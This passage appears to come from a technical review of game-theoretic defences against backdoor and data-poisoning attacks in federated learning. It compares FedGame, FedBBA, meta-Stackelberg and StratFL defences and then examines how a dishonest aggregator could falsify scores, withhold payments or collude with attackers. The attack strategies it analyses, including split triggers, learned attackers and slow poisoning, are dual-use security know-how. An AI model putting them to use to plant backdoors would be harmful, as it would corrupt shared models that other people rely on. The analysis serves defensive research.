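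Lian and colleagues also used Neural Cleanse to repair models that already contained a backdoor. With the four pieces in the corners of the image, the split backdoor still worked 58.4 percent of the time after the repair, compared with 35.4 percent for a backdoor trained on the whole trigger in the same positions. No single piece kept working after the whole trigger had stopped. These figures do not show that FedGame would fail, because it only has to tell clients apart, which is easier than repairing a model and can be done with a rough reconstruction of the trigger. But FedGame's tests placed the pieces close together, and Lian and colleagues found that splitting the trigger gives the attacker no advantage in that layout.

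Lian and colleagues review nineteen attack studies and name only one that tested FedGame, *DBA-DFL* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). *DBA-DFL* splits triggers among attackers in a network without a central aggregator. Jia and colleagues designed FedGame for an aggregator that can compare all the clients, so this attack does not directly test the original defence.

The attacker in *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) has full information about the system and adapts to the defence. Such attacks broke the defences in that study with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and in some cases with one. FedGame's simulated attacker is weaker because it has to guess which trigger the aggregator will look for.

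### FedBBA: outliers and reputation

In March 2026, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues proposed a minimax defence called FedBBA in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*. The aggregator compares the clients' updates with one another and keeps a reputation score for each client, without searching for triggers or using root data.

Each client's update is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The aggregator looks for a line onto which the points project with very high or very low kurtosis. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution. If nine updates project to 0 and one to 1, it is 8.1, and if the updates form two equal groups, each at a single point, it is 1. A small group of attackers therefore produces high kurtosis, and a large group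 produces low kurtosis. Wehbi and colleagues explain the method in terms of high values, but their algorithm can search for either.

In a demonstration with 30 clients, ten of them poisoned, this method clearly separated the two groups, while principal component analysis, a common method that finds the direction of greatest variance, did not.

The aggregator then groups the clients by their positions on the line, lowers the reputation of those that look anomalous and raises the reputation of the others. Reputation combines a client's past behaviour with the variability of its recent updates. As printed, the formula gives a client a higher reputation when its updates vary more, although it is meant to reward stability.

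### The attacker's best response

The game assumes that a client's weight falls steadily as it poisons more of its data. If client $i$ has reputation $R_i$ and poisons a share $\rho_i$ of its examples, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{R_i + \theta - \kappa\rho_i}{\sum_j (R_j + \theta - \kappa\rho_j)}$$

where $\theta$ is a constant and $\kappa$ is how strongly the aggregator reacts to suspicious updates. The attacker wants to maximise the sum of $w_i\rho_i$ over its clients, and the aggregator wants to minimise it. Unlike the sum in FedGame, this product gives the attacker no credit for poison that the aggregator ignores.

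To simplify the problem, Wehbi and colleagues replace the denominator with a constant $C$, the sum of $R_j + \theta$ over all clients. The attacker's payoff from client $i$ becomes

$$\frac{(R_i+\theta)\rho_i - \kappa\rho_i^2}{C}$$

The first term is the gain from poisoning more and the second is the loss of weight. The payoff peaks where its slope, $(R_i + \theta - 2\kappa\rho_i)/C$, is zero:

$$\rho_i^* = \frac{R_i+\theta}{2\kappa}$$

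If this is greater than 1, the attacker poisons everything.

With $R_i = \theta = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1$, the attacker poisons half of its examples. Its weight is then half that of an honest client with the same reputation. If 12 of 40 clients do this, they have about 18 percent of the total weight instead of 30 percent. Doubling $\kappa$ would halve the poisoning, but the attacker's weight relative to an honest client would stay the same.

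The best response is nonzero whenever $R_i + \theta$ is positive. In this case, a client that has lost its entire reputation still poisons a quarter of its examples. That may be enough, since a tenth was enough for the car that trained alone in the vehicular study. Wehbi and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium deters full poisoning, but their condition on $\kappa$ permits $R_i = \theta = \kappa = 1$, where full poisoning is the best response.

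The proof that an equilibrium exists applies to the surrogate game, in which the denominator is constant. In the original game, attackers that poison more also shrink the denominator, which reduces the weight they lose. If the 12 clients in the example coordinate, their best response rises from 50 to 54 percent. Wehbi and colleagues call the surrogate's equilibrium an approximate equilibrium of the original game but do not bound the error.

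The aggregator has no real choice in this game, because a higher $\kappa$ always reduces the attacker's payoff, so it picks the highest value available. In practice, a high value could also punish honest clients whose data are unusual. Wehbi and colleagues recommend tuning the maximum to limit such errors, but the payoffs do not account for these errors, so the game cannot determine how strict the defence should be.

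### Tests on road signs

Wehbi and colleagues trained models to recognise German and Belgian road signs. Each round used 40 of 300 clients, up to 30 percent of them malicious. The simulated attacks used one trigger with one target class, one trigger at several intensities with different targets, or several triggers that had to appear together. The table gives the attack success rates after 100 rounds. RDFL and RoPE are earlier defences that look for outliers among the updates.

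| Attack and signs | No defence | RDFL | RoPE | FedBBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger, German | 100% | 42.4% | 55.8% | 10.8% |
| One trigger, Belgian | 100% | 53.5% | 56.7% | 1.1% |
| Several intensities, German | 100% | 67.0% | 76.4% | 5.8% |
| Several intensities, Belgian | 100% | 56.1% | 49.0% | 4.9% |
| Several triggers together, German | 100% | 75.6% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
| Several triggers together, Belgian | 100% | 31.9% | 23.8% | 1.8% |

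Accuracy under FedBBA was between 94.6 and 98.1 percent, within about 1.5 points of the undefended model in every case. FedBBA had the lowest attack success rate in all six comparisons.

The results for the German signs are less certain than they appear in the table. Wehbi and colleagues also varied how much past behaviour and variability counted towards reputation. With equal weights, the setting they chose for the main experiments, the backdoor worked 16 percent of the time, compared with 10.8 percent in the main result. The success rate was 22 percent with a weight of 0.6 on past behaviour, 41 percent with 0.7 and 21 percent with 0.8. These jumps suggest large random differences between runs, and the worst settings did no better than RDFL did in the main comparison. Equal weights also had the lowest success rate of the nine settings tested, so part of the advantage may be luck.

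The tests with several triggers assume that the model reacts only when all of them are present. Lian and colleagues found no model that strictly needed every piece of its trigger, even among models trained on the whole trigger, so single triggers would have been worth testing too.

FedBBA was not compared with FedGame, and the published figures do not show which is better. FedGame was tested with twice the share of compromised clients and had root data. Its attack success rates also appear to include images that already belonged to the target class, whereas FedBBA's include only misclassified images. The simulated attacker in the FedBBA tests adjusted how much it poisoned but did not shape its updates to avoid outlier detection. No independent tests against an attacker that does so seem to exist yet.

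## Defences planned over the whole training run

An attacker can exploit defences that treat each round separately, such as FedGame and FedBBA, by doing a little damage in each round and letting it build up. Suppose the aggregator can use a loose filter or a strict one. The loose filter lets an attacker shift the model's only parameter by 0.1 per round. The strict filter prevents this but rejects some useful updates, which leaves the parameter 0.3 away from its best value. The loose filter does less harm in a single round, but if honest clients correct only 2 percent of the accumulated shift per round, it leaves the parameter 3.2 away from its best value after 50 rounds.

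The detector in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (2025) checks how much each input feature contributes to a client's predictions. Its designers expect it to miss weak attacks that last 50 rounds or more. In preliminary tests, adding up the changes from round to round exposed slow poisoning after about 20 rounds, but with more false alarms. *When to Intervene?* (2026) lists several attacks since 2024 in which the attacker chooses which rounds to poison or keeps its updates consistent across rounds.

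### An attacker that learns a plan

In *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, Li, Sun and Zheng (2022) built an attacker that uses reinforcement learning to plan for the long term. It tries out actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Each reward is the rise in the shared model's loss since the attacker's last turn. The rewards add up to the loss at the end minus the loss at the start, so the attacker can accept a round in which the loss falls if that leads to a larger rise later.

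The attacker cannot practise on the real system, because training would be over before it had learned enough. It therefore builds a simulator in three overlapping phases:

1. The compromised clients behave honestly and collect the shared models they receive. From the changes between models, they reconstruct examples that resemble the clients' data.
2. The attacker simulates the server and the honest clients with these examples and its own data, and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.
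3. The compromised clients use the policy in the real system.

The attacker needs to know the aggregation rule, the learning rate, the number of clients, the share of clients that the server selects and the number of rounds. It does not need to see honest clients' updates. In the experiments, the attack did more damage than earlier attacks, including against robust aggregation rules, even when the attacker trained only on its own data. Li, Sun and Zheng did not test the attack against rules that use a client's history. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023) describes a learned attack that plants backdoors.

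### A game over many rounds

Two of the attack's designers later helped to develop a defence against such planners. Pan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*, presented it at a workshop, and Li and colleagues published a fuller version in 2024. They model training as a Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the players' actions. The game has these parts:

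- **State:** the shared model $w_t$ at the start of round $t$.
- **Attacker's type:** $\xi$, which covers the goal, method and settings of every malicious client. The defender knows only a probability distribution $Q$ over types.
- **Attacker's action:** the updates that its selected clients send.
- **Defender's action:** an aggregation rule and a repair method for the finished model.
- **Rewards:** the defender's reward is the negative of the repaired model's loss on clean data. The attacker's reward rises when the model obeys the trigger, when its loss on clean data increases, or both, depending on the type.

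The defender first commits to a policy with parameters $\theta$. An attacker of type $\xi$ then chooses the policy $\phi_\xi^*$ that gives it the highest reward against this defence. In each round, the selected clients send their updates and the aggregator combines them according to its policy. Unlike the defender, the attacker knows which of the selected clients it controls.

A policy that could produce any new model would have to set millions of numbers, so Li and colleagues reduce the choice to three per round. The first is a maximum length for updates, and the aggregator shrinks longer ones. The second is the share of extreme values that the trimmed mean drops. The third controls the repair, which either limits how strongly neurons can respond or removes some of them. The aggregator tests the repair on a copy of the model in every round but sends out a repaired model only at the end of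 training or when a client leaves.

### Committing to a policy that adapts

Let $J_D$ be the defender's total reward over the training run, with later rewards counting for less. A Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium maximises its average over attack types:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}\left[J_D(\theta,\phi_\xi^*,\xi)\right]$$

The defender then uses the same policy throughout, even after the attacker's behaviour has revealed its type. In a meta-Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender instead commits to a starting policy and a way of adapting it:

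$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[J_D\left(\theta+\eta\hat\nabla J_D(\tau),\,\phi_\xi^*,\,\xi\right)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the record of play against the actual attacker, $\hat\nabla J_D(\tau)$ is the direction, estimated from that record, in which the defender should change its policy, and $\eta$ is the step size. The attacker anticipates this step, so $\phi_\xi^*$ is its best response to the adapted policy.

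An example shows how adaptation changes the best starting point. Suppose the defence has one setting, $x$, and faces one of two equally likely attacks that do not react to it. The defender's loss is $x^2$ against the first attack and $3(x-1)^2$ against the second. A defender that cannot adapt should choose $x=0.75$, which gives an average loss of 0.375. If the defender can take one gradient step with $\eta=1/8$, the step moves $x$ a quarter of the way to 0 under the first attack and three quarters of the way to 1 under the second. The defender should then start at 0.25, which gives an average loss of 0.070 after adapting, compared with 0.164 if it starts at 0.75.

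A defender could also keep a probability for each attack type and update these probabilities after every round. Pan and colleagues reject this approach because it is too hard to compute when model updates contain many numbers and can take any value. The gradient step lets the defender adapt without identifying the attack type.

### Training in simulation and adapting during the run

The aggregator first trains its policy in a simulated system with 10 clients, while the real system has 100. It starts with 100 root images for handwritten digits or 200 for colour photographs, and uses generative models to produce more. It uses these images only to train the defence. A digit classifier trained on the generated images alone reached 57 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for ordinary federated learning.

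The aggregator repeats the following steps 100 times:

1. It samples ten attacks.
2. It adapts its current policy to each one.
3. It lets each learned attacker find a response to the adapted policy.
4. It uses the results to improve the starting policy.

Learned attackers also serve as proxies for attacks the defender does not know about. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (2023) argues that a defence that withstands these attackers may also withstand weaker attacks. For unknown backdoors, another model generates triggers that are as damaging as possible.

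Once real training begins, the aggregator keeps adapting its policy for the first 50 rounds when training on digits, or the first 100 when training on photographs. It does the calculations while it waits for clients to respond, which can take up to ten minutes per round. It cannot calculate its real reward without the clients' data, so it estimates the reward using its generated images, triggers reconstructed with Neural Cleanse, and images inferred from the clients' updates.

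The aggregator infers these images much as the spying aggregator does in the privacy games. It reconstructs 32 per round, then blurs or distorts them to protect privacy. Clients must therefore trust the aggregator with approximate copies of their data, and the method conflicts with secure aggregation. The source of the root data is unclear. The main text describes it as a random sample from all clients' data, but according to the appendix, the aggregator reconstructed the 200 initial images from updates in the first 20 rounds.

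### What the convergence result leaves open

Li and colleagues prove that pre-training reaches an approximate first-order equilibrium, where no small change in either player's policy parameters would raise that player's payoff at a rate above $\varepsilon$. The number of iterations needed is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the number of samples per iteration is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about 64 times as many samples in total.

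The condition requires only that the defender's payoff be nearly flat around the chosen policy. A very different policy could be much better, and the flat point could even be a minimum. Pan and colleagues use this weaker condition because a full meta-Stackelberg equilibrium may not exist.

The proof makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the attacker has found its best attack whenever its payoff is flat. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that no theory justifies this and cite experiments instead. The second is that anything that benefits one player harms the other. This is true when the attacker wants to wreck the model. Pan and colleagues believe it is also true for backdoors, but under the published rewards both players do well if the model classifies clean images correctly and gives images with the trigger the attacker's chosen label. A defender that maximised this reward would have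 little reason to remove a backdoor. The experiments appear to add a backdoor term to the defender's reward, since the aggregator uses triggers to estimate it.

The experiments also use a different algorithm from the one in the proof. The algorithm in the proof accounts for how the starting policy affects the adaptation step, which requires second derivatives. To save computing time, Li and colleagues use a shortcut based on Reptile, which ignores this effect. In the example with two attacks, a one-step version of the shortcut settles at $x=0.5$ instead of 0.25, with an average loss of 0.094 instead of 0.070.

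A further result limits how much worse the defence can do against an attack that was not part of pre-training. The limit grows with how easily an observer could tell the new attack from the simulated ones by watching the whole run. Over hundreds of rounds, even small differences between attacks become easy to recognise, and the limit becomes as large as the highest total reward possible, so it guarantees nothing.

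### Tests against fixed and learned attacks

The most detailed results are for a simpler version of the defence, whose simulated attackers use fixed methods instead of learning. Li and colleagues tested it on colour photographs with 100 clients. Ten of these were selected per round, and between five and twenty were malicious for each kind of attack. The table gives the average accuracy after 500 rounds, followed by the attack success rate. NeuroClip is the repair that limits how strongly neurons respond.

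| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust | FLTrust with NeuroClip | Pre-trained defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8%, 10.0% | 71.4%, 10.7% | 71.0%, 10.6% | 70.5%, 10.0% |
| Reversed updates | 13.7%, 3.1% | 68.3%, 10.5% | 66.6%, 9.7% | 68.6%, 6.4% |
| Backdoor | 71.4%, 100% | 71.5%, 100% | 71.0%, 10.6% | 71.1%, 1.4% |
| Distributed backdoor | 70.1%, 78.2% | 70.1%, 80.5% | 66.2%, 99.5% | 67.0%, 28.4% |
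| Reversed updates and backdoor | 31.0%, 82.2% | 69.1%, 100% | 68.2%, 2.7% | 69.5%, 0.3% |

The pre-trained defence kept accuracy high and did far better than the others against the distributed backdoor, though that attack still worked more than a quarter of the time. FLTrust with NeuroClip has the same results to four decimal places with no attack and under the ordinary backdoor, so one entry may be a copying error. Every attack in the table was also part of pre-training, so the table tests whether the defence can recognise and counter attacks it has seen.

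The full version, trained against learned attackers, adapted quickly to learned attacks meant to wreck the model, on both digits and photographs. The simpler version adapted slowly on digits and failed on photographs. The full version also did almost as well against one fixed attack when pre-training left that attack out as when pre-training included it.

Learned backdoors were harder to stop. On digits, they worked 21.0 percent of the time under the full defence, compared with 99.0 percent under Krum. On photographs, when the aggregator knew the target class but not the trigger, the backdoor still worked almost half the time at the end of training. Li and colleagues report that inferring clients' data and reconstructing the trigger reduced the backdoor's effect by nearly 70 percent. The most privacy-invasive part of the defence therefore provides much of its protection against unknown triggers.

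Both stages of the defence are necessary. The next table gives the accuracy under the attack with reversed updates.

| Version of the defence | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and adaptation | 89.5% | 68.6% |
| Pre-training only | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Adaptation only | 41.3% | 37.6% |

Without adaptation, the pre-trained policy did no better than plain averaging on photographs, so it may offer little protection against an attack that begins before it has adapted. Accuracy also depended on the root data. On the digits, it fell to 69.0 percent with 20 root images instead of 100, and to 75.7 percent with a heavily skewed sample. Both samples were missing at least one digit. Li and colleagues fixed the random seeds and do not report how much the results vary between runs.

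### Remembering each client's behaviour

An aggregator can learn over time which clients to trust, instead of adapting to the attack as a whole. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to do this. In each round, the aggregator uses the direction and size of each client's update, and the update's effect on accuracy, to revise the probability that the client is malicious. It then raises, lowers or keeps the client's trust score.

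In tests on photographs with ten clients, two of them malicious, the learned policy reached 61.5 percent accuracy, but the backdoor still worked 41.4 percent of the time. Given a random malicious client and a random honest one, the method rates the malicious one as more suspicious only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. With such weak evidence from each round, remembering past rounds is of little use. The training reward also depends on knowing which clients are malicious, so the aggregator has to learn the policy in simulation.

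### StratFL: two players that update their beliefs

StratFL, the October 2026 method of Twarakavi and Nadendla, also relies on each client's record but requires no pre-training. To pass the server's test, a client's model has to improve on the last shared one by at least a small margin $\epsilon$, set to 1 percent. With the sign error in the published formula corrected, the evidence against client $k$ in round $t$ is

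$$c_{k,t}=\sigma\left(\ell_{k,t}-(1-\epsilon)\,\ell_{t-1}\right)$$

where $\ell_{k,t}$ is the loss of the client's model on the server's private data, $\ell_{t-1}$ is the loss of the last shared model, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The server's belief that the client is compromised is the average of $c_{k,t}$ over the last five rounds.

Suppose the last shared model had a loss of 0.50. An honest client lowers it to 0.40 and an attacker raises it to 0.70. The evidence is 0.48 against the honest client and only 0.55 against the attacker, although the attacker did obvious damage. Multiplying the difference in losses by a large constant before applying $\sigma$ would separate clients much better.

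The attacker forms its own belief by comparing the loss of the new shared model with that of its poisoned model. The attacker then moves first by changing how strongly it poisons, and the server follows by changing the clients' weights. This reverses the order in the game of Li and colleagues, where the defender commits before training starts.

Twarakavi and Nadendla call this an adversarial search, but neither player plans several rounds ahead. Each takes one gradient step per round, based on the expected result of that round. The model accounts for future rounds only through the attacker's concern for staying hidden. After five honest rounds, earlier attacks no longer affect the server's belief, so an attacker could poison one round in every six without its past attacks counting against it.

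### How StratFL performed

Twarakavi and Nadendla trained models for 50 rounds with ten clients, of which between one and nine were compromised. On digits, StratFL kept accuracy above 99 percent with up to seven compromised clients. Its accuracy declined with eight and fell to 10 percent, the same as guessing, with nine. Accuracy under the median and the trimmed mean fell to 10 percent with five compromised clients. On photographs, every method lost accuracy as the number of compromised clients grew, but StratFL lost the least with up to five.

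But with four or fewer attackers, every method, including plain averaging, stayed near 99 percent on the digits, because a compromised client in the simulated attack can reverse its honest update but cannot make it larger. If four of ten clients fully reverse equal updates, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the honest update, so the model learns more slowly but still moves in the right direction. A single attacker able to send the −19 from the first example would ruin a plain average, and the published tests do not show how StratFL would perform against such an attacker.

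The server's weights settled within about ten rounds and then closely matched the clients' true types. This speed is hard to explain from the published method, in which weights start at 1 and change by 0.01 times the gradient. If the server takes one step per round, a weight needs an average gradient of 10 to reach zero in ten rounds. With one attacker among ten clients, a small error remained. If it came entirely from the attacker's weight, the attacker still had about a third of the weight of a fully trusted client.

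### What the aggregator must know about the attacker

The defence of Li and colleagues requires a list of possible attacker goals and a simulated attacker that pursues each one well, but not the exact number of malicious clients. In one test, the aggregator trained with between 5 and 50 percent malicious clients and then outperformed Krum and a clipped median when the true share was 20, 30 or 40 percent. The defence assumes that an adaptive attacker looks only at the current model, which excludes attackers that use information from earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues concede that a universal defence would need a very large set of simulated attacks and a long pre-training phase.

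StratFL assumes that a harmful update raises the loss on clean data, instead of requiring a list of attacks or the number of attackers. Loss on clean data is a reasonable test for reversed updates, but a backdoored model can pass it. Twarakavi and Nadendla leave backdoors to future work.

Both methods also need representative clean data. Twarakavi and Nadendla criticise FLTrust for unrealistically assuming that the server can train on its own data, yet their server has 1,000 private images for testing clients. This is at least five times as many root images as Li and colleagues start with, although StratFL does not reconstruct images from the clients' updates.

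## Where the models rely on an honest aggregator

The aggregator holds the clean data that these defences use to judge updates, and clients have to trust its results. Hsu, Huang and colleagues write in *FedTrust* that most federated learning algorithms "implicitly assume" that the aggregator is honest. In *Efficient Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Machine Learning*, Behnia, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2023) observe that most earlier protocols assume that the sum is correct, and they doubt that this is safe in practice.

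Some papers state the assumption openly. Kuehne-Schlinkert (2026), in *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning*, describes the server as "trusted and not corruptible" and puts a malicious or compromised server "out of scope". Commey and colleagues assume a server that "faithfully executes the protocol", and Cai, Han and Meng (2025), in *VFEFL*, use almost the same words. These last two papers call the server honest-but-curious, but for results about poisoning and payments this assumption is as strong as full trust, because such a server never reports a false score, withholds a payment or swaps the model.

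### What the aggregator knows and decides

The table compares the main models discussed so far. The last column covers only what clients can check under the published design.

| Model | Aggregator's role | What only it knows | What it decides alone | What a client can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicular game (Sagduyu and colleagues) | No central aggregator; each car averages its neighbours' models | Each car knows its own data | Each car does its own averaging | Its own averaging |
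| Penalties for outlying reports (Dorner and colleagues) | Averages reports, charges clients | All reports | Charges and refunds | Its distance from the announced average |
| Charges for large updates (Chakarov and colleagues) | Averages updates, charges clients | All updates | Charges and refunds | The part of the charge based on its own update |
| Payment for passing a test (Commey and colleagues) | Tests, pays for and averages updates | Test examples and results | Which updates pass | Whether it got paid |
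| Gaming framework (Kim and colleagues) | Sets tests, rewards and sanctions | Private test results | Whom to audit and punish | Whatever the platform discloses |
| Privacy game (Zhang and colleagues) | Spies, but averages correctly | Its reconstructions and what they are worth to it | How long to attack | Nothing about the spying |
| FedGame | Scores clients, weights updates | Root data, suspected trigger, scores | Every client's weight | The new model |
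| FedBBA | Looks for outliers, weights updates | All updates and reputations | Every client's weight | The new model |
| Meta-Stackelberg defence (Li and colleagues) | Filters updates, repairs the model | Root data and images inferred from updates | Filter settings and repair | The new model |
| StratFL | Tests clients' models, weights them | 1,000 test images, beliefs about clients | Every client's weight | A rough guess at its own weight |

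Each client can check only its own part of the calculation. The vehicular game removes the central aggregator but still requires trust. Its defender is a single player who decides whether to defend and bears the burden of doing so, though no party in the network has that role. Each car would have to run the defence itself and trust the others to do the same.

### Authority over updates

The aggregator is the obvious choice to decide which updates count because it already receives all of them. Clients that judged their own updates would accept them all, and an attacker could win a vote among clients by registering enough fake ones. Commey and colleagues list the server as a player in their game, but it has no actions or payoff and only applies a rule.

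An intruder who takes over the aggregator acquires the same authority. In the earlier two-by-two example, suppose that a central server runs the defence and that breaking into it reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.60. The attacker can then send out any model, so the attack always succeeds, even when the defence is on. The attacker's net gain is 0.40, and the defender loses at least 1, compared with an average loss of 0.075 at the original equilibrium.

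A better filter for clients' updates would not reduce this loss. It might make the server a more attractive target, because attackers would gain less by going through clients. The server could also judge updates without keeping its judgements secret, although the models usually give it both the authority and the secrecy.

### Commitment that nobody can observe

Models in which the server is the Stackelberg leader, such as that of Li and colleagues, assume that the other player believes the server's commitment. This is partly reasonable because the server can publish its code in advance, but publishing code does not prove that the server is running it.

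In the earlier checking game, committing to check slightly more than 40 percent of updates raised the aggregator's payoff from 1.4 to almost 2.6. But once the client trains every time, the aggregator can stop checking and earn 3. An honest client will not notice, because a check has no effect on a genuine update. A client that expects the aggregator to stop checking will start faking updates again, and the aggregator's payoff will fall back to 1.4. Being able to prove that it checks is therefore worth about 1.2 per update to the aggregator.

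Economists have studied this problem in auctions. In *Credible Auctions* (2020), Akbarpour and Li ask when an auctioneer who deals with each bidder privately can break the rules unnoticed. Suppose the winner is supposed to pay the second-highest bid, and the top two bids are 100 and 60. The auctioneer can charge the winner 99 by pretending that another bidder offered 99. Akbarpour and Li call a deviation safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation earns the auctioneer more than following the rules. An auction in which the winner pays its own bid is credible because the winner knows exactly what it owes.

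A round of federated learning resembles a sealed-bid auction because each client sends a private message and receives an answer that depends on other clients' messages, which it cannot see. The test for an auctioneer therefore also applies to an aggregator that owes its clients money.

### False payments

Under the mechanism of Commey and colleagues, a client receives nothing if its model does badly on the server's private examples. A dishonest server can falsely claim that a good update failed this test, keep the payment of 10, and still include the update in the average.

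Clients have a cost of 2, so they would keep taking part as long as the server paid for slightly more than 20 percent of their updates. In theory, the server could refuse to pay for almost 80 percent of good updates. That would look suspicious, since Commey and colleagues expect honest updates to pass nearly every time. But a server that falsely rejected only 5 percent would save 1,000 over 40 rounds with 50 honest clients, and no client could prove that its own rejection was false.

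The penalties of Dorner and colleagues look safer because the charges and refunds add up to zero, leaving the server with neither a profit nor a loss. But that is a property of the formula, and no client sees all the payments. Suppose all ten clients honestly report 1.0, so nobody owes anything. The server announces an average of −1.0 and tells each client separately that the other nine reported about −1.22. These numbers are consistent, since

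$$\frac{1.0 + 9 \times (-1.22)}{10} \approx -1.0$$

Each client is 2 away from the announced average, so its charge before the refund is $4C$. The other clients are supposedly only 0.22 away, so the refund is about $0.05C$. Each client therefore pays $3.95C$, and the server keeps a total of $39.5C$ that it should not have collected.

Two clients could expose this lie by comparing their reports, because each knows that it did not report −1.22. Akbarpour and Li's test assumes that participants cannot do this, which is probably true of ten million phones but probably not of ten hospitals. Competitors may also be unwilling to show each other their reports.

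Dorner and colleagues mention a version without this weakness, in which clients send their messages publicly and pay one another. Anyone could then calculate the average and every payment, so the clients would no longer have to trust the server's arithmetic. But they would have to reveal their updates to their competitors and be able to make binding promises to pay.

### Fewer players

Leaving the aggregator out of the game also simplifies the mathematics. In a game with two players and two actions each, a separate equation gives each player's equilibrium probability. If the aggregator becomes a third player, a client's expected payoff depends on the product of the other two players' probabilities, and the equations have to be solved together. The convergence proof of Li and colleagues requires the defender's reward to be a constant minus a fixed multiple of the attacker's reward, so it does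 not cover a game in which the aggregator has interests of its own.

Security researchers normally study one threat at a time, but defenses developed separately against two threats may not protect against both together. The protocols of Hsu and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that the clients are honest, and check the aggregator's sum. Each client sends the others a short fingerprint of its update, which they use to check the total. If a malicious client sends the aggregator a different update from the one it fingerprinted, the check fails and an honest aggregator appears to have cheated.

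A model that assumes an honest aggregator also cannot represent collusion between the aggregator and malicious clients. In the FedGame example, the six compromised clients have 1.6 percent of the total weight. If the aggregator secretly works for the attackers, it can raise the compromised clients' share to 99 percent by swapping their scores with those of the honest clients. FedBBA's reputations and StratFL's beliefs are equally easy to falsify. The published success rates for these defences apply only when the aggregator reports the scores it computes.

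### An operator with no reason to cheat

Perhaps the most persuasive reason to assume an honest aggregator is that whoever runs the training usually wants a good model. Chakarov and colleagues give the server the goal of minimising the clients' average loss, and Li and colleagues define its reward in much the same way. A company that trains a phone keyboard for its own customers would gain little by making it worse.

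Kuehne-Schlinkert considers a different setting, with roughly five to fifty named organisations, such as manufacturers that train a quality-control model together. He argues that trusting the server is commercially realistic there, because the operator is subject to contracts and information-security rules. Contracts discourage cheating, but a client needs evidence to enforce one. His method is meant to provide evidence against clients, so that the group can exclude them or take action under the contract, but it gives clients no comparable evidence against the server.

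A server that wants an accurate model can still cheat its clients in several ways. It can use a client's update without paying for it, which does not make the model worse. If it competes with its clients, it can also keep the accurate model for itself and send them a worse one.

In the averaging task of Dorner and colleagues, the server can make the clients' estimates worse without losing any accuracy itself. Suppose each of ten clients has an estimate with an expected squared error of 1, so the average of all ten has an error of 0.10. The server adds random noise with a variance of 0.9 to the average before sending it out. Even if the clients know about the noise and weight their own data optimally, their error rises to 0.55, while the server still has the clean average. A client that adds the same amount of noise to its report does less harm, because averaging divides the noise by the number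 of clients.

The version of their scheme without money punishes suspicious clients with noise. A dishonest server could add noise for other reasons and call it punishment, and a client could not tell whether it deserved the noise because it does not know the true average. With the defence of Li and colleagues, a dishonest server could keep the repaired version of the final model and hand over one that still contains a backdoor.

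### When the model does not depend on the updates

If the aggregator replaces the model, the convergence proofs no longer apply, because they describe a model that moves by the average of the clients' updates. The incentive proofs also fail, because in the mechanisms of Dorner et al. and Chakarov et al., a client balances its effect on the model against its payment. When its update has no effect, only the payment matters.

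If the aggregator ignores clients' updates, a client under the rule of Chakarov and colleagues should send an update of zero, which incurs the lowest charge. Under the rule of Dorner and colleagues, it should report the average it expects the server to announce, regardless of its own data. Clients that merely believe the aggregator ignores their updates have the same reason to stop sending honest ones, so incentive compatibility depends on their trust as well as on the aggregator's behaviour.

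### Inspecting updates and hiding them

Clients that distrust the aggregator have good reason to hide their individual updates from it. Secure aggregation lets them do this when the updates are simply averaged, but most defences and payment rules in the table need more information than the sum of the updates.

In the earlier example of secure aggregation, two clients have updates 3 and 5, and the aggregator learns only the total, 8. Under the charge for large updates, the first client should receive $16C$ and the second should pay $16C$, because $5^2 - 3^2 = 16$. If both updates were 4, neither client would owe anything. The total is 8 in both cases, so the aggregator cannot calculate the payments from it. FedGame and StratFL have the same problem because they must run each client's model separately.

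Letting the aggregator see individual updates makes poisoning easier to detect, but it also makes spying easier. Hiding the updates removes information that the defence against poisoning needs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, noting that privacy technologies "restrict what can be inspected or audited". Cai and colleagues add that inspecting encrypted models may itself leak information about them.

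Cryptography can reduce the conflict. In VFEFL, a scheme by Cai and colleagues, each client encrypts its model and attaches proofs that it followed the protocol. The server, which holds a small clean dataset, can then test specified relationships between the encrypted models without reading them. Several earlier schemes reviewed in the same paper split the work between two servers that must not collude, or use a trusted third party. VFEFL needs neither, but it requires at least two honest clients, and the server must still follow the protocol.

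Papers on secure aggregation can also seem to cover more than they do. According to Behnia and colleagues, several leading protocols, including the one by Bonawitz and colleagues, assume that a "malicious" server attacks only privacy, so their security proofs do not show that the model the server sends back is correct.

Keeping the tests secret also prevents honest clients from checking their results, even when the aggregator sees everything. Commey and colleagues keep the test examples private, and Kim and colleagues rely partly on private tests, because clients that knew the tests could tailor their updates to pass them. Publishing the examples after training would let clients check past scores, provided that the aggregator had fixed the examples beforehand and could not swap them.

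### Who audits whom

In most of the papers that propose "audits", the aggregator audits the clients, so these audits don't check the aggregator. Kim and colleagues use the word for a platform's choice of which clients to investigate and punish. Kuehne-Schlinkert uses it for a test that the server gives every client in every round, to detect clients that tamper with the shared model to learn about other clients' data.

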